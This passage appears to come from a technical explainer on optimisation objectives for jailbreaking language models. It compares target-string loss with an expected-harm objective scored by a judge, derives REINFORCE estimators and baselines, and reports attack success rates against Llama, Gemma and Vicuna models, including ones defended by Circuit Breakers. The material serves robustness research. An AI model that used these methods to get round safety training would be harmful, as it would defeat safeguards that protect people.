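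Newer judges are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average errors of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 12.7% for its larger successor, Llama Guard 4 12B, although on a different mix of benchmarks. All these figures add up overconfidence in both "harmful" and "safe" verdicts, so they don't directly measure the error in an average harm score, where false alarms and missed harms partly cancel.

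Even without calibration, if the judge's scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, as the HarmBench judge's are, the objective is roughly the probability that the judge will label a sampled response harmful. Calibration is needed to interpret it as the probability that the response is actually harmful.

The judge's scores also don't have to be calibrated, because an attack only needs them to rank prompts correctly. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on models that read images, compared the judge GPT-5 mini with human labels and found that it missed 23% of harmful responses and flagged 5% of harmless ones. If these rates held for every prompt, a true harm probability $p$ would give an average score of $0.05 + 0.72p$. This average is not the true probability, but it rises with $p$, so the search would still choose the right prompt. The ranking fails only if the judge makes more errors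 on responses to some prompts than to others, and a search that maximises the judge's score tends to find such error-prone prompts.

### Two prompts that the objectives rank differently

Let $a$ be the probability that a response begins with the target opening. Let $q$ be the share of harmful responses among those that begin this way, and $r$ the share among all others. The harm probability is then

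$$p = a\,q + (1-a)\,r$$

The target-string objective depends only on $a$. Suppose prompt A makes the opening 60% likely, but the model follows it with harmful text 2% of the time and otherwise refuses. Prompt B makes the opening 5% likely, but half of the responses that start with it are harmful, as are a fifth of all other responses.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target opening, $a$ | 0.60 | 0.05 |
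| Harmful share with the opening, $q$ | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Harmful share without the opening, $r$ | 0 | 0.20 |
| Target-string objective, $\log a$ | −0.51 | −3.00 |
| Harm probability, $p$ | 0.012 | 0.215 |

The target-string objective favours prompt A, which makes the target opening twelve times as likely, while the expected-harm objective favours prompt B, which is about 18 times as likely to produce a harmful response. Most of prompt B's harm (0.19 of 0.215) comes from responses that don't start with the target opening.

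Further optimising the opening would hardly help prompt A, because even a certain opening would only raise the harm probability to 0.02. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the usual account of optimised attacks, in which minimising the loss maximises the probability of a harmful answer. For a target-string loss, the formula shows that this is true only if $q$ is larger than $r$ and the search raises $a$ without lowering $q$ or $r$ much. The target-string objective does not measure $q$ or $r$.

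Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) also point out in *AdvPrefix* that the likelihood of an opening is the summed probability of every response that starts with it, including the harmless ones. A search can therefore improve the objective by making harmless responses more likely. They call the total probability of all harmful responses the "oracle objective", which is expected harm with a yes-or-no judge. They considered it impractical because there are too many harmful responses to add up. Geisler and colleagues instead estimate the sum from a few responses.

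### How often a likely opening leads to harm

Geisler and colleagues report a real case that resembles prompt A. GCG with a target string found a prompt for Gemma 1.1 7B that made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model completed the response harmlessly, in an almost mocking tone. GCG with the expected-harm objective got a harmful response from the same model.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in 800 hand-labelled GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Prompts with a lower target-string loss led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete, off-topic or unrealistic answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. The team then wrote the target opening into the response and let the model continue. This sets $a$ to 1, so the success rate directly measures $q$. Refusals disappeared, but the failure rate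 remained high.

Target likelihood gives some indication of whether an attack will succeed. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) plotted it for attacks on Vicuna 13B. Prompts with a high loss, meaning a low target likelihood, generally failed, but successes and failures overlapped considerably among prompts with a low loss. They identified successes by phrase matching, which detects refusals but does not measure how harmful an answer is. Their result suggests that it is reasonable to discard prompts that make the target opening very unlikely, but that likelihood is a poor guide to which of the remaining prompts to keep.

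### The consistency argument

Geisler and colleagues use cases like these in a more general argument for their objective:

1. A strong attack needs a consistent objective, meaning one whose improvement always makes the attack stronger.
2. The likelihood of a target string is not consistent.
3. Expected harm is consistent, given a sound judge and enough samples.
4. Evaluations that rely on an inconsistent objective therefore overstate how robust a model is.

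The demand for consistency comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They re-examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. All thirteen were weaker than their developers had claimed, and in five cases the lessons included the need for a consistent loss. Under their test, a loss is inconsistent if the attack could still fail even with a perfect optimiser that always finds the best value of the loss. Target likelihood fails this test, as prompt A shows, and Zhu and colleagues came close to carrying it out when they forced the opening.

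An attack can succeed without a consistent objective, however. Optimising for target strings has produced many working jailbreaks, including the prompts that Zou and colleagues transferred to commercial models. Consistency matters more for interpreting failure. If a thorough search with a consistent objective finds nothing, the model is probably robust to the kinds of edits that the search allowed. With an inconsistent objective, the search may have failed because it optimised the wrong quantity.

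Tramèr and colleagues want the loss for a strong attack to be easy to optimise as well as consistent, and expected harm can be hard to optimise. If the starting prompt has a harm probability of one in 10,000, a batch of 100 samples will contain no harmful response 99% of the time. The average score is then about zero for this prompt and for most small edits of it, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. The likelihood of a target string changes at least slightly with almost every edit. When a model refuses nearly everything, an objective that distinguishes between edits may therefore work better than expected harm, even if it is inconsistent. Geisler and colleagues address this problem by adding promising responses that the model did not sample, which biases the estimate.

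### Whether expected harm is consistent in practice

With a perfect judge and an exact average, expected harm equals the probability that one sampled response is harmful, so it is consistent with single-sample success by definition. It is not consistent with greedy success, because in the two-token model discussed earlier, an edit could raise the share of compliant samples while the greedy response remained a refusal. Geisler and colleagues report greedy success, so even an exact version of their objective would not be strictly consistent with their measure. They partly correct for this by giving the greedy response extra weight when they choose the final prompt.

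Real attacks also have to estimate the average from a few responses. With four independent samples from each of the two example prompts, there is a 36% chance that neither set contains a harmful response, so prompts A and B look equally good. With 20 samples each, the chance falls below 1%. Geisler and colleagues use at most four responses per step, only one of which is a random sample. They acknowledge in an appendix that the resulting loss is not strictly consistent, especially between steps, because the responses and the baseline for comparing scores both keep changing, but they report that it tracks the progress of an attack well. The consistency claim therefore applies to the ideal objective, and how closely the implemented loss follows it has to be tested experimentally.

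The requirement of a sound judge is harder to meet. For their PGD attack, Geisler and colleagues optimised against one HarmBench judge, based on Mistral 7B, and tested with another, based on Llama 2 13B. On Gemma 1.1 2B, with responses of 128 tokens, the success rate was 96% under the first judge and 70% under the second. When they optimised for a target string instead, the rates were 66% and 58%. The larger gap under the expected-harm objective suggests that the attack partly overfitted to the judge used in optimisation. The expected-harm objective still gave the higher success rate under the test judge, and that rate rose to 82% when the test used responses of up to 512 tokens.

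A lenient judge can also bring back the weakness of target strings. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the response contained only the target opening, yet HarmBench's judge labelled it unsafe. StrongREJECT's judge scored it 0.13. An attack that maximises the HarmBench judge's verdicts could therefore produce empty agreement, much as a target-string attack does. How well expected harm works as an objective depends on how the judge's instructions and training define harm.

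### Whether inconsistent objectives overstate robustness

A weak attack overstates a model's robustness, whatever the attack's objective. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the objective's contribution by keeping the search fixed and changing only the score that guides it. On Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded on 8% of 100 requests when guided by the likelihood of a target opening, and on 59% when guided by the judged harmfulness of the response. The harmfulness score uses a single response to each prompt rather than an average over samples, so the result supports judging the content of responses but provides little evidence about sampling.

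A badly chosen target string accounts for part of the gap. The method of Zhu and colleagues keeps the target-string objective but picks openings that the model is likely to produce and tends to follow with a full answer, which raises both $a$ and $q$. When Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with such openings on Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose from 35% to 70%, close to the 73% that the expected-harm objective achieved from the standard opening. The better openings helped much less on a version of the model with the Circuit Breakers defence. An evaluation with a well-chosen target string may therefore be nearly as informative as one with the expected-harm objective on one model, but miss most of the vulnerability of another.

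Popular target strings also become less useful over time, because developers can train models specifically against them. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritise these responses. Zhu and colleagues saw signs that this may already have happened. Newer models often produced the standard opening and then corrected themselves, but remained vulnerable to other openings. If so, an attack that uses the standard opening tests only the case the model was trained to handle.

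Evaluations can also understate robustness, because a lenient judge can make even a weak attack look more successful than a careful reading of the responses would. On Gemma 2, Zhu and colleagues counted about 10% of GCG attacks as successful by hand, while some automatic judges counted close to 40%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the choice of judge affects the apparent benefit of defences as well as the apparent strength of attacks. The claim that inconsistent objectives overstate robustness is therefore safest when attacks are compared under the same reliable judge.

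### The target string as a special case

The two objectives are closely related mathematically. Imagine a judge that gives a score of 1 to every response that begins with the target opening $y^{*}$ and 0 to everything else. The expected score is then exactly the probability of the opening:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ h(y) \right] = P(y^{*} \mid \tilde{x})$$

Maximising this probability is the same as maximising its logarithm, which is the target-string objective. A target-string attack therefore optimises expected harm under a very crude definition of harm.

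Geisler and colleagues describe the connection in terms of sampling. REINFORCE, the method they use to estimate gradients, weights the log-likelihood gradient of each sampled response by its score. If the sampler returns $y^{*}$ every time, whatever the prompt, and the score of $y^{*}$ is fixed at 1, the estimate reduces to

$$\nabla \log P(y^{*} \mid \tilde{x})$$

which is the gradient that ordinary GCG follows. In this sense, the target-string objective is a biased estimator of expected harm. It replaces the model's distribution with one response that a person wrote in advance, and it assumes that this response is harmful without looking at what follows. More samples of the same string would not reduce the bias, whereas real samples from the model would show whether the prompt leads to harm.

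### Why the mean

Geisler and colleagues chose to maximise the mean of the harm scores because it leads to a simple gradient estimate and, with a calibrated judge, can naturally be interpreted as a probability. They note that an attack could maximise other statistics instead.

When nearly all scores are 0 or 1, the mean also has the practical advantage of rising whenever the probability of harm rises. An objective such as the median would stay at 0 until more than half of the responses were harmful, so a search could not use it to distinguish a harm probability of 0.01 from one of 0.4. The mean is also easy to estimate, since the average score of any number of independent samples, even one, is an unbiased estimate of it.

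For a single prompt and a yes-or-no judge, the prompt with the highest expected harmfulness is also the best for an attacker who needs one success or many. This is because the chance of at least one harmful response in $n$ draws and the chance that all of $k$ draws are harmful both increase with $p$, the probability that a response is harmful. The best attack can depend on the objective when the attacker spreads attempts over several prompts, or when the judge gives graded scores. For example, a prompt whose responses all score 0.45 on StrongREJECT has a higher mean than one whose responses score 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, but only the second produces responses above the usual threshold of 0.5.

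## Estimating the gradient of expected harm with REINFORCE

An average harm score measures how harmful a prompt's responses are, but not which edits would make them more harmful. GCG and PGD get that information from a gradient, which measures how a small change in each part of the prompt affects the objective. The gradient is harder to compute for expected harm than for a target string, because the program picks tokens at random before the judge scores a response. Geisler and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient statistically with REINFORCE.

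### Why sampling blocks backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards through a calculation and multiplies together the derivatives of its steps, so every step needs a useful derivative. The step that samples a token from the model's probabilities doesn't have one. Backpropagation still works for the steps from the prompt to those probabilities, even though the prompt consists of discrete tokens, because attacks represent each position as a row of zeros with a single 1 and treat these entries as continuous numbers.

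Suppose the program samples the first token by drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It picks "Well" if $u$ is below 0.4 and "Sorry" otherwise. With $u = 0.7$, it picks "Sorry". An edit that raises the probability of "Well" to 0.41 changes neither the token nor the judge's score, so the derivative of the score is zero. The token changes only when the probability passes 0.7, where the score jumps and has no derivative.

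Over many draws, however, the share of responses starting with "Well" rises from 40% to 41%. The average score changes smoothly with the prompt even though no individual score does, so it has a gradient, but backpropagation through a sampled response cannot compute it.

### The log-derivative identity

REINFORCE differentiates the probabilities of the responses instead of the responses themselves. Expected harm is a sum over all possible responses:

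$$\mathbb{E}[h(y)] = \sum_y h(y)\, P(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

The judge compares each response with the original request, so the score of a given text stays the same when the prompt changes. Only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[h(y)] = \sum_y h(y)\, \nabla P(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the edited prompt, and the model's parameters stay fixed. We can differentiate the sum term by term because a limit on response length makes it finite.

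This sum is far too long to compute, and samples cannot estimate it directly because its terms are not weighted by probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies the missing weights:

$$\nabla \log P = \frac{\nabla P}{P} \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \nabla P = P \, \nabla \log P$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[h(y)] = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, h(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ h(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \right]$$

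The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses. An attacker can therefore draw $K$ responses, have the judge score them, and estimate the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} h(y_i)\, \nabla \log P(y_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Each sampled response shifts the prompt towards making that response more likely, in proportion to its harm score. Once a response has been sampled, its tokens are fixed, so backpropagation works on its log-probability just as it does for a target string. The judge only has to return a number, so it could be a commercial model with private parameters or even a person.

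Ronald Williams named the method REINFORCE in 1992. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) also lists the names "score-function estimator" and "likelihood ratio method". In reinforcement learning, the gradient is usually used to update a model's parameters. Geisler and colleagues instead keep the parameters fixed and update the prompt.

Their general definition of the objective also allows a judge that takes the edited prompt as input. The score of a given text would then depend on the prompt, so the gradient would need an extra term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla h]$.

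### Subtracting a baseline

The basic estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose every response scores 1 whatever the prompt. Then no edit to the prompt can change expected harm, so the true gradient is zero. But an estimate from one sample is $\nabla \log P(y)$, which points in a different direction for each response, and these directions cancel out only over many samples. Mohamed and colleagues plot such a case, in which a constant reward of 100 produces varying estimates of a zero gradient.

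The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from each score. This leaves the expectation unchanged because the log-likelihood gradient averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})] = \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, \frac{\nabla P(y \mid \tilde{x})}{P(y \mid \tilde{x})} = \nabla \sum_y P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so their changes must cancel. It follows that

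$$\mathbb{E}\left[ (h(y) - b)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ h(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \right] - b \cdot 0$$

The second step takes $b$ out of the average, which requires $b$ to be independent of the response whose score it adjusts. Without this condition, an attacker could set $b = h(y)$, and the estimate would be zero for every sample.

The other samples provide a suitable baseline. The leave-one-out baseline for response $i$ is the average score of the remaining $K-1$ responses, so its weight in the estimate is

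$$w_i = h(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} h(y_j)$$

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves that independent samples satisfy the condition. *ARMS* (2021) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to training language models from human feedback. The method doesn't need a separately trained model to predict the expected reward.

If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the harmful response has a baseline of 0 and a weight of 1. Each harmless response has a baseline of $1/3$ and a weight of $-1/3$. The gradient now points towards making the harmful response more likely and the three harmless ones less likely. The weights always sum to zero, so they depend only on how the responses' scores compare. If three responses score 1 and the fourth scores 0.6, the fourth gets a weight of $-0.4$, even though it would count as a successful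 attack.

A simpler baseline is the average of all four scores, which gives weights of 0.75 and $-0.25$ in the first example. This average breaks the independence condition because it includes the response's own score. However, the weights are exactly three quarters of the leave-one-out weights, and in practice the step size can compensate for such a constant factor, as Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*.

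### Equal scores

If all four responses get the same score, every leave-one-out weight is zero. The gradient estimate is then zero, and the attack learns nothing from the batch, whether all the responses were refusals or all were harmful. Geisler and colleagues avoid this by adding an imaginary extra response with a score of 0.1 to every baseline:

$$w_i = h(y_i) - \frac{1}{K} \left( 0.1 + \sum_{j \ne i} h(y_j) \right)$$

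| Scores of the four responses | Leave-one-out weights | Modified weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 for each | −0.025 for each |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and three times −1/3 | 0.975 and three times −0.275 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 for each | 0.225 for each |

The objective now steers the prompt away from every response in a batch of refusals and towards every response in a batch of harmful ones. The first weight is small, but this does not affect how GCG ranks candidate prompts, because multiplying every candidate's score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

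The modification would not bias the estimate if the four responses were independent samples from the model, because the baseline still excludes each response's own score. For the same reason, it adds little information about how to elicit a harmful response. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and making one wording less likely mostly makes other refusals more likely. The modified baseline allows the search to continue, but finding a harmful response can still take a long time.

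### The variance when harm is rare

A model with only two possible responses shows how serious this problem is. The response is harmful with probability $p$ and scores 1, or it is harmless and scores 0. A single number $\theta$ stands for the prompt and sets the probability through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Expected harm equals $p$, and its gradient is

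$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

The log-likelihood gradient is $1-p$ for the harmful response and $-p$ for the harmless one. Without a baseline, a one-sample estimate is therefore $1-p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p(1-p)$, as it should be. Its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 - p^2(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)^3$$

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a relative error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$.

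| Harm probability | True gradient | Relative standard deviation, one sample | Chance that four samples are all harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 10 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | 99.6% |

At a harm probability of 0.001, the noise in one sample is about 32 times as large as the gradient. Averaging n samples divides the noise by only the square root of n, so it takes about 1,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient and about 100,000 to reduce it to a tenth of that. The estimator is unbiased at any sample size, but in small batches it is almost always zero and otherwise far too large.

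The leave-one-out baseline hardly helps here. When harm is rare, the average score of the other samples is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little. With four samples, the estimate is zero if all are harmless and 0.25 if exactly one is harmful, which is about 250 times the true gradient.

Han and Hu derive the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate, an average score that gives more weight to responses with larger log-likelihood gradients. In the two-response model this baseline is $1-p$, or 0.999 at a harm probability of 0.001, and with it every sample, harmful or not, gives exactly the right gradient. But this works only because there are two responses, so making refusal less likely always makes harm more likely. The baseline also requires knowing $p$, and an attacker who knew $p$ could compute the gradient without sampling. A real model has many harmless responses,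 and the attacker cannot learn from any baseline which harmful responses the batch missed.

### Adding responses that the model did not sample

Geisler and colleagues therefore combine up to four kinds of response at each step.

| Response | Where it comes from | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The attacker supplies it in advance, usually as the standard target opening or as a harmful response from an earlier attack, perhaps on another model | A direction towards harm from the first step |
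| Greedy | The model generates it from the current prompt | A cheap indication of the model's typical response |
| Random | The model samples it from the current prompt at a low temperature | A chance of finding harmful responses that the attacker did not anticipate |
| Stored harmful | The attack keeps a likely harmful response that the model produced at an earlier step | Repeated use of a rare success |

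At first there is no stored harmful response. If the seed scores 1 and the other two responses are refusals, the modified weights are about 0.97 for the seed and $-0.37$ for each refusal. The attack therefore begins much like a target-string attack, but it also tries to make the model's current refusals less likely. Geisler and colleagues also set a minimum score for the seed, because the judge often scores a bare opening as zero, which would remove the seed's influence.

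Later the attack can move away from the seed. In one traced run against Llama 3 8B, the random sample was harmful at step 7 and became the stored response, and the greedy response was harmful from step 17. The seed became more likely during the first steps, then less likely once the greedy response was harmful. The attack had therefore moved on to responses the model was more likely to give. The mechanism worked as intended here, but one run doesn't show how often it does. In the ablations, adding only a random sample to the seed did not help.

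### The bias from off-policy responses

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the distribution from which a system draws its actions. Here, the policy is the model's distribution over responses to the current prompt. The seed and the stored response are off-policy because they don't come from that distribution. The greedy response is generated from the current prompt, but it appears in every batch, no matter how unlikely the model is to sample it.

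The true gradient weights each response by its probability, but the estimate of Geisler and colleagues gives an off-policy response full weight however improbable it is. Suppose the seed has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the current prompt. One edit doubles this probability, and another leaves it unchanged but raises the total probability of all other harmful responses from 0.010 to 0.011. The second edit adds 0.001 to expected harm, a billion times as much as the first. But only the first edit raises the seed's log-likelihood, by 0.69, so the seed's part of the loss favours that edit. The other responses in the batch only partly offset this bias, which the target-string objective shares.

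Importance weighting is the standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. If responses come from a distribution $Q$ instead of the model's distribution $P$, multiplying each term by $P/Q$ restores the right average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[ h(y)\, \nabla \log P(y) \right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[ \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\, h(y)\, \nabla \log P(y) \right]$$

The distribution $Q$ must give some probability to every response that the model could produce, so the attacker cannot use a fixed seed alone. Suppose the attacker uses the seed half the time and samples from the model otherwise. An ordinary response is then half as likely under $Q$ as under the model, so its weight is 2, while the seed's weight is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. The estimate is unbiased again, but the seed has almost no influence on it, and the problem of rare harm returns. The seed gives useful guidance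 only because the biased estimate gives it too much weight.

The correction also causes a problem for stored responses, because the weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the new prompt than under the prompt that produced the response, the weight is about 14,000, and if each is 10% less likely, it is about 0.00003. A few responses with huge weights can dominate the average, which Han and Hu identify as the main drawback of weighting whole responses.

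Researchers often cap or clip the weights to control this, which introduces some bias. Han and Hu show that when the weights are clipped, adding a constant to every reward changes the average estimate. The proof that a baseline leaves this average unchanged requires the log-likelihood gradient to average to zero, which holds for samples from the model and for properly weighted samples, but generally fails once the weights are clipped. Geisler and colleagues go further and omit the weights, so the imaginary score of 0.1 affects what their loss favours on average as well as how noisy it is. They believe that importance weighting could remove most of the bias, but chose the simpler loss because it worked well.

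Other choices also make their loss differ from the stated expectation. They sample the random response at a low temperature, but compute the loss with the model's unmodified probabilities. They give early tokens more weight than later ones. If two responses begin with the same words, those words take the higher of the two scores, so that a refusal late in one response does not penalise an opening that can also lead to harm. Each choice is reasonable for a search with few samples, but together they bias the loss as an estimate of expected harm, and using more responses of the same kinds would not remove that bias.

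Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimates because these can guarantee that an optimisation converges, but they say biased ones are sometimes useful. Lacking that guarantee matters less here because GCG changes whole tokens, so the theory for smooth optimisation would not apply anyway. A biased search can still find a harmful prompt, and anyone can then estimate that prompt's probability of harm from fresh random samples. The loss reached during the search should not be used as that estimate.

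### Scoring new prompts with fixed responses

After computing a gradient, GCG has hundreds of candidate prompts to compare. Generating and judging new responses for all of them would be expensive. Geisler and colleagues instead keep the current responses and their weights fixed, and compute only how likely each candidate prompt makes those same responses. The candidate's score is

$$S(\tilde{x}') = \sum_i w_i \log P(y_i \mid \tilde{x}')$$

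A high score means the candidate makes known harmful responses more likely and known refusals less likely. The score contains no information about responses outside the batch. In the following made-up example, the batch has one harmful response and one refusal, with leave-one-out weights of 1 and $-1$.

| | Current prompt | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the known harmful response | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
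| Probability of the known refusal | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of new harmful responses | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Probability of other refusals | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Score from the fixed responses | −4.09 | −1.61 | −3.69 |
| Harm probability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

Candidate A scores much higher, mainly because it replaces the known refusal with other refusals. Candidate B is about 15 times as likely to produce a harmful response, but its harmful responses are not among the fixed ones.

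The score is more reliable for small changes to the prompt. At the current prompt, its gradient equals the REINFORCE estimate up to a constant factor. For a slightly different prompt, the change in a response's log-likelihood is close to the proportional change in its probability, so a response that becomes 10% more likely gains 0.095. This approximation fails for larger changes. A response that becomes 100 times as likely gains only 4.6. The score also rises without limit as a refusal becomes less likely. Reducing a refusal's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million adds as much to the score as making a harmful response 1,000 times as likely, but it can raise the probability of harm by at most 0.001.

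Han and Hu describe a similar limit for model training, where a common loss based on old samples guarantees improvement only if the new model stays close to the one that generated them. Training methods often enforce this by limiting how much each update can change the model. GCG changes only one token at a time, but a single token can change a model's responses considerably.

Two features of the attack limit the effect of ranking errors caused by the fixed responses. The attack generates fresh responses at the next step, which soon show whether a candidate has led only to new refusals. And once the greedy response is harmful, the attack accepts a new prompt only if the greedy response to that prompt is harmful too. Neither feature helps if a promising candidate ranks too low on the fixed responses, because the attack never generates responses to it.

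The baseline also makes scores from different steps hard to compare. With plain leave-one-out weights, a batch of four refusals and a batch of four harmful responses both give a score of zero. Geisler and colleagues suggest that dropping the baseline might make the loss more consistent from step to step.

### Other ways to use a judge's score

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) instead makes the sampling step differentiable, using the Gumbel-softmax trick. Adding random Gumbel noise to each logit and picking the token with the largest total selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The trick replaces picking the largest total with another softmax, which returns a blend of tokens, usually dominated by one. Because the noise does not depend on the prompt, backpropagation can pass through the blend to the logits and on to the prompt.

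Wichers and colleagues feed each blended token back into the model to produce the next one. They then give the blended response to a safety classifier and backpropagate from its score to the prompt. The gradient passes through the classifier, so it includes information about which changes would make the response less safe. REINFORCE uses only the final score, so it must sample a harmful response before it can make such responses more likely.

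The relaxation has drawbacks. A blend of tokens is not real text, so the gradient is computed for an approximation of the model's behaviour. The attacker needs the parameters of both the target model and the judge, and the judge must accept blended tokens as input. Backpropagation also has to pass through every decoding step, and Wichers and colleagues optimised with responses of only four tokens. Most harmful answers are much longer, and judging them by their first few words would bring back some of the problems of target strings.

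In a third approach, the attacker trains another language model to write the prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez and colleagues (2022), is an early example. Let $A_\phi(x)$ be the probability that an attacker model with parameters $\phi$ writes prompt $x$. The same log-derivative identity gives

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[h(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ h(y)\, \nabla_\phi \log A_\phi(x) \right]$$

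The target model's probabilities don't appear on the right-hand side, because they don't depend on $\phi$. The attacker needs only the target's responses, so this method also works on commercial systems. Geisler and colleagues note that earlier jailbreaks based on reinforcement learning usually took this form.

| Approach | What the gradient updates | Needed from the target model | Needed from the judge |
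|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE on the prompt | The prompt | Parameters | Scores |
| Relaxed sampling | The prompt | Parameters | Parameters |
| Trained attacker | The attacker model | Responses | Scores |

Wichers and colleagues compared relaxed sampling with a trained attacker in the style of Perez and colleagues, using 200 prompts from each. They measured the share of prompts that were unique and drew an unsafe response from a two-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA model. According to a separate, larger classifier that read both prompt and response, the share was 33% for relaxed sampling and 11% for the trained attacker. When the classifier read only the response, the share was 12% for both. According to the smaller classifier used in the optimisation, the share for relaxed sampling was 71%, but they observed that the search sometimes found prompts that misled this classifier into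 labelling safe responses unsafe. Access to a classifier's gradients may make its mistakes easier to exploit. A variant of relaxed sampling with a penalty for unnatural prompts reached 86% when the larger classifier read both texts and 62% when it read only the response.

These results favour the best version of relaxed sampling over a trained attacker on short responses from an older model. Wichers and colleagues did not test REINFORCE applied directly to the prompt, so the results don't show how that version would compare with it.

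## What experiments show about the expected-harm objective

Geisler and colleagues tested their objective in two existing attacks, GCG and PGD. They ran each attack on the 200 standard HarmBench requests, once with a target string and once with the expected-harm objective, and kept the other settings almost unchanged. The targets were five open chat models with two to eight billion parameters. After each attack, the model generated one greedy response to the optimised prompt, and the HarmBench judge based on Llama 2 13B evaluated up to 512 tokens of it. The figures below, which the paper labels ASR@512, are therefore success rates for greedy responses.

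| Model | GCG, target string | GCG, expected harm | PGD, target string | PGD, expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The expected-harm objective raised the success rate in all ten comparisons, by an average of 25 percentage points under GCG and 16 under PGD. Under GCG, it doubled the success rate on Llama 3 8B. There was little room for improvement on Vicuna, since the target string already worked on most requests. The smallest gain, five points for PGD on Llama 2 7B, could be due to chance in a sample of 200 requests.

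Each attack ran only once per request, although GCG's search is partly random. Tan and colleagues repeated their GCG attacks ten times with different random seeds, and the success rates had standard deviations of about two to five points. Most of the gains in the table are far larger than these deviations.

The table compares attacks with equal numbers of steps, but each step takes longer with the expected-harm objective. In a timing experiment, a GCG step took 9.4 times as long on average with expected harm as with a target string, and a PGD step took 33 times as long. For GCG, most of the extra time goes into ranking hundreds of candidate prompts by the likelihood of long responses instead of one short opening.

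Geisler and colleagues therefore also gave target-string GCG ten times as many steps on 50 of the requests. On Llama 3 8B, the expected-harm attacks were still ahead for most running times. However, the comparison uses the same judge that guided the expected-harm attack to evaluate the first 128 tokens of each response, which probably favours that attack.

### The circuit-breaker defence

On Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, GCG's success rate rose from 2% with the target-string objective to 23% with the expected-harm objective. The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, from 2% to 50%. The 50% comes from a run with better seeds, which were harmful responses that earlier attacks had drawn from the undefended model. That run therefore covered only requests on which those attacks had succeeded.

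The requests left out were presumably harder. If the earlier attacks were the ones that succeeded on 73% of requests, and the defended model resisted the remaining 27%, the success rate over the full set would be about 0.37. The 0.02 and 0.50 results therefore differ in objective, seed and set of requests.

An appendix to the paper allows a fairer comparison by repeating the attacks with Zhu and colleagues' AdvPrefix openings, which serve as the target string under one objective and the seed under the other.

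| Opening | Llama 3 8B, target string | Llama 3 8B, expected harm | With Circuit Breakers, target string | With Circuit Breakers, expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| AdvPrefix | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

On the undefended model, the expected-harm objective adds 38 points with the standard opening but only 11 with the better one. On the defended model, it adds 21 points with the standard opening and 34 with the better one. The defence therefore works fairly well against the objective or the better opening alone, but fails on about half the requests when an attacker uses both.

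Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its responses. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt at the requested behaviour as a success, so it may pass these responses even if they contain little usable information.

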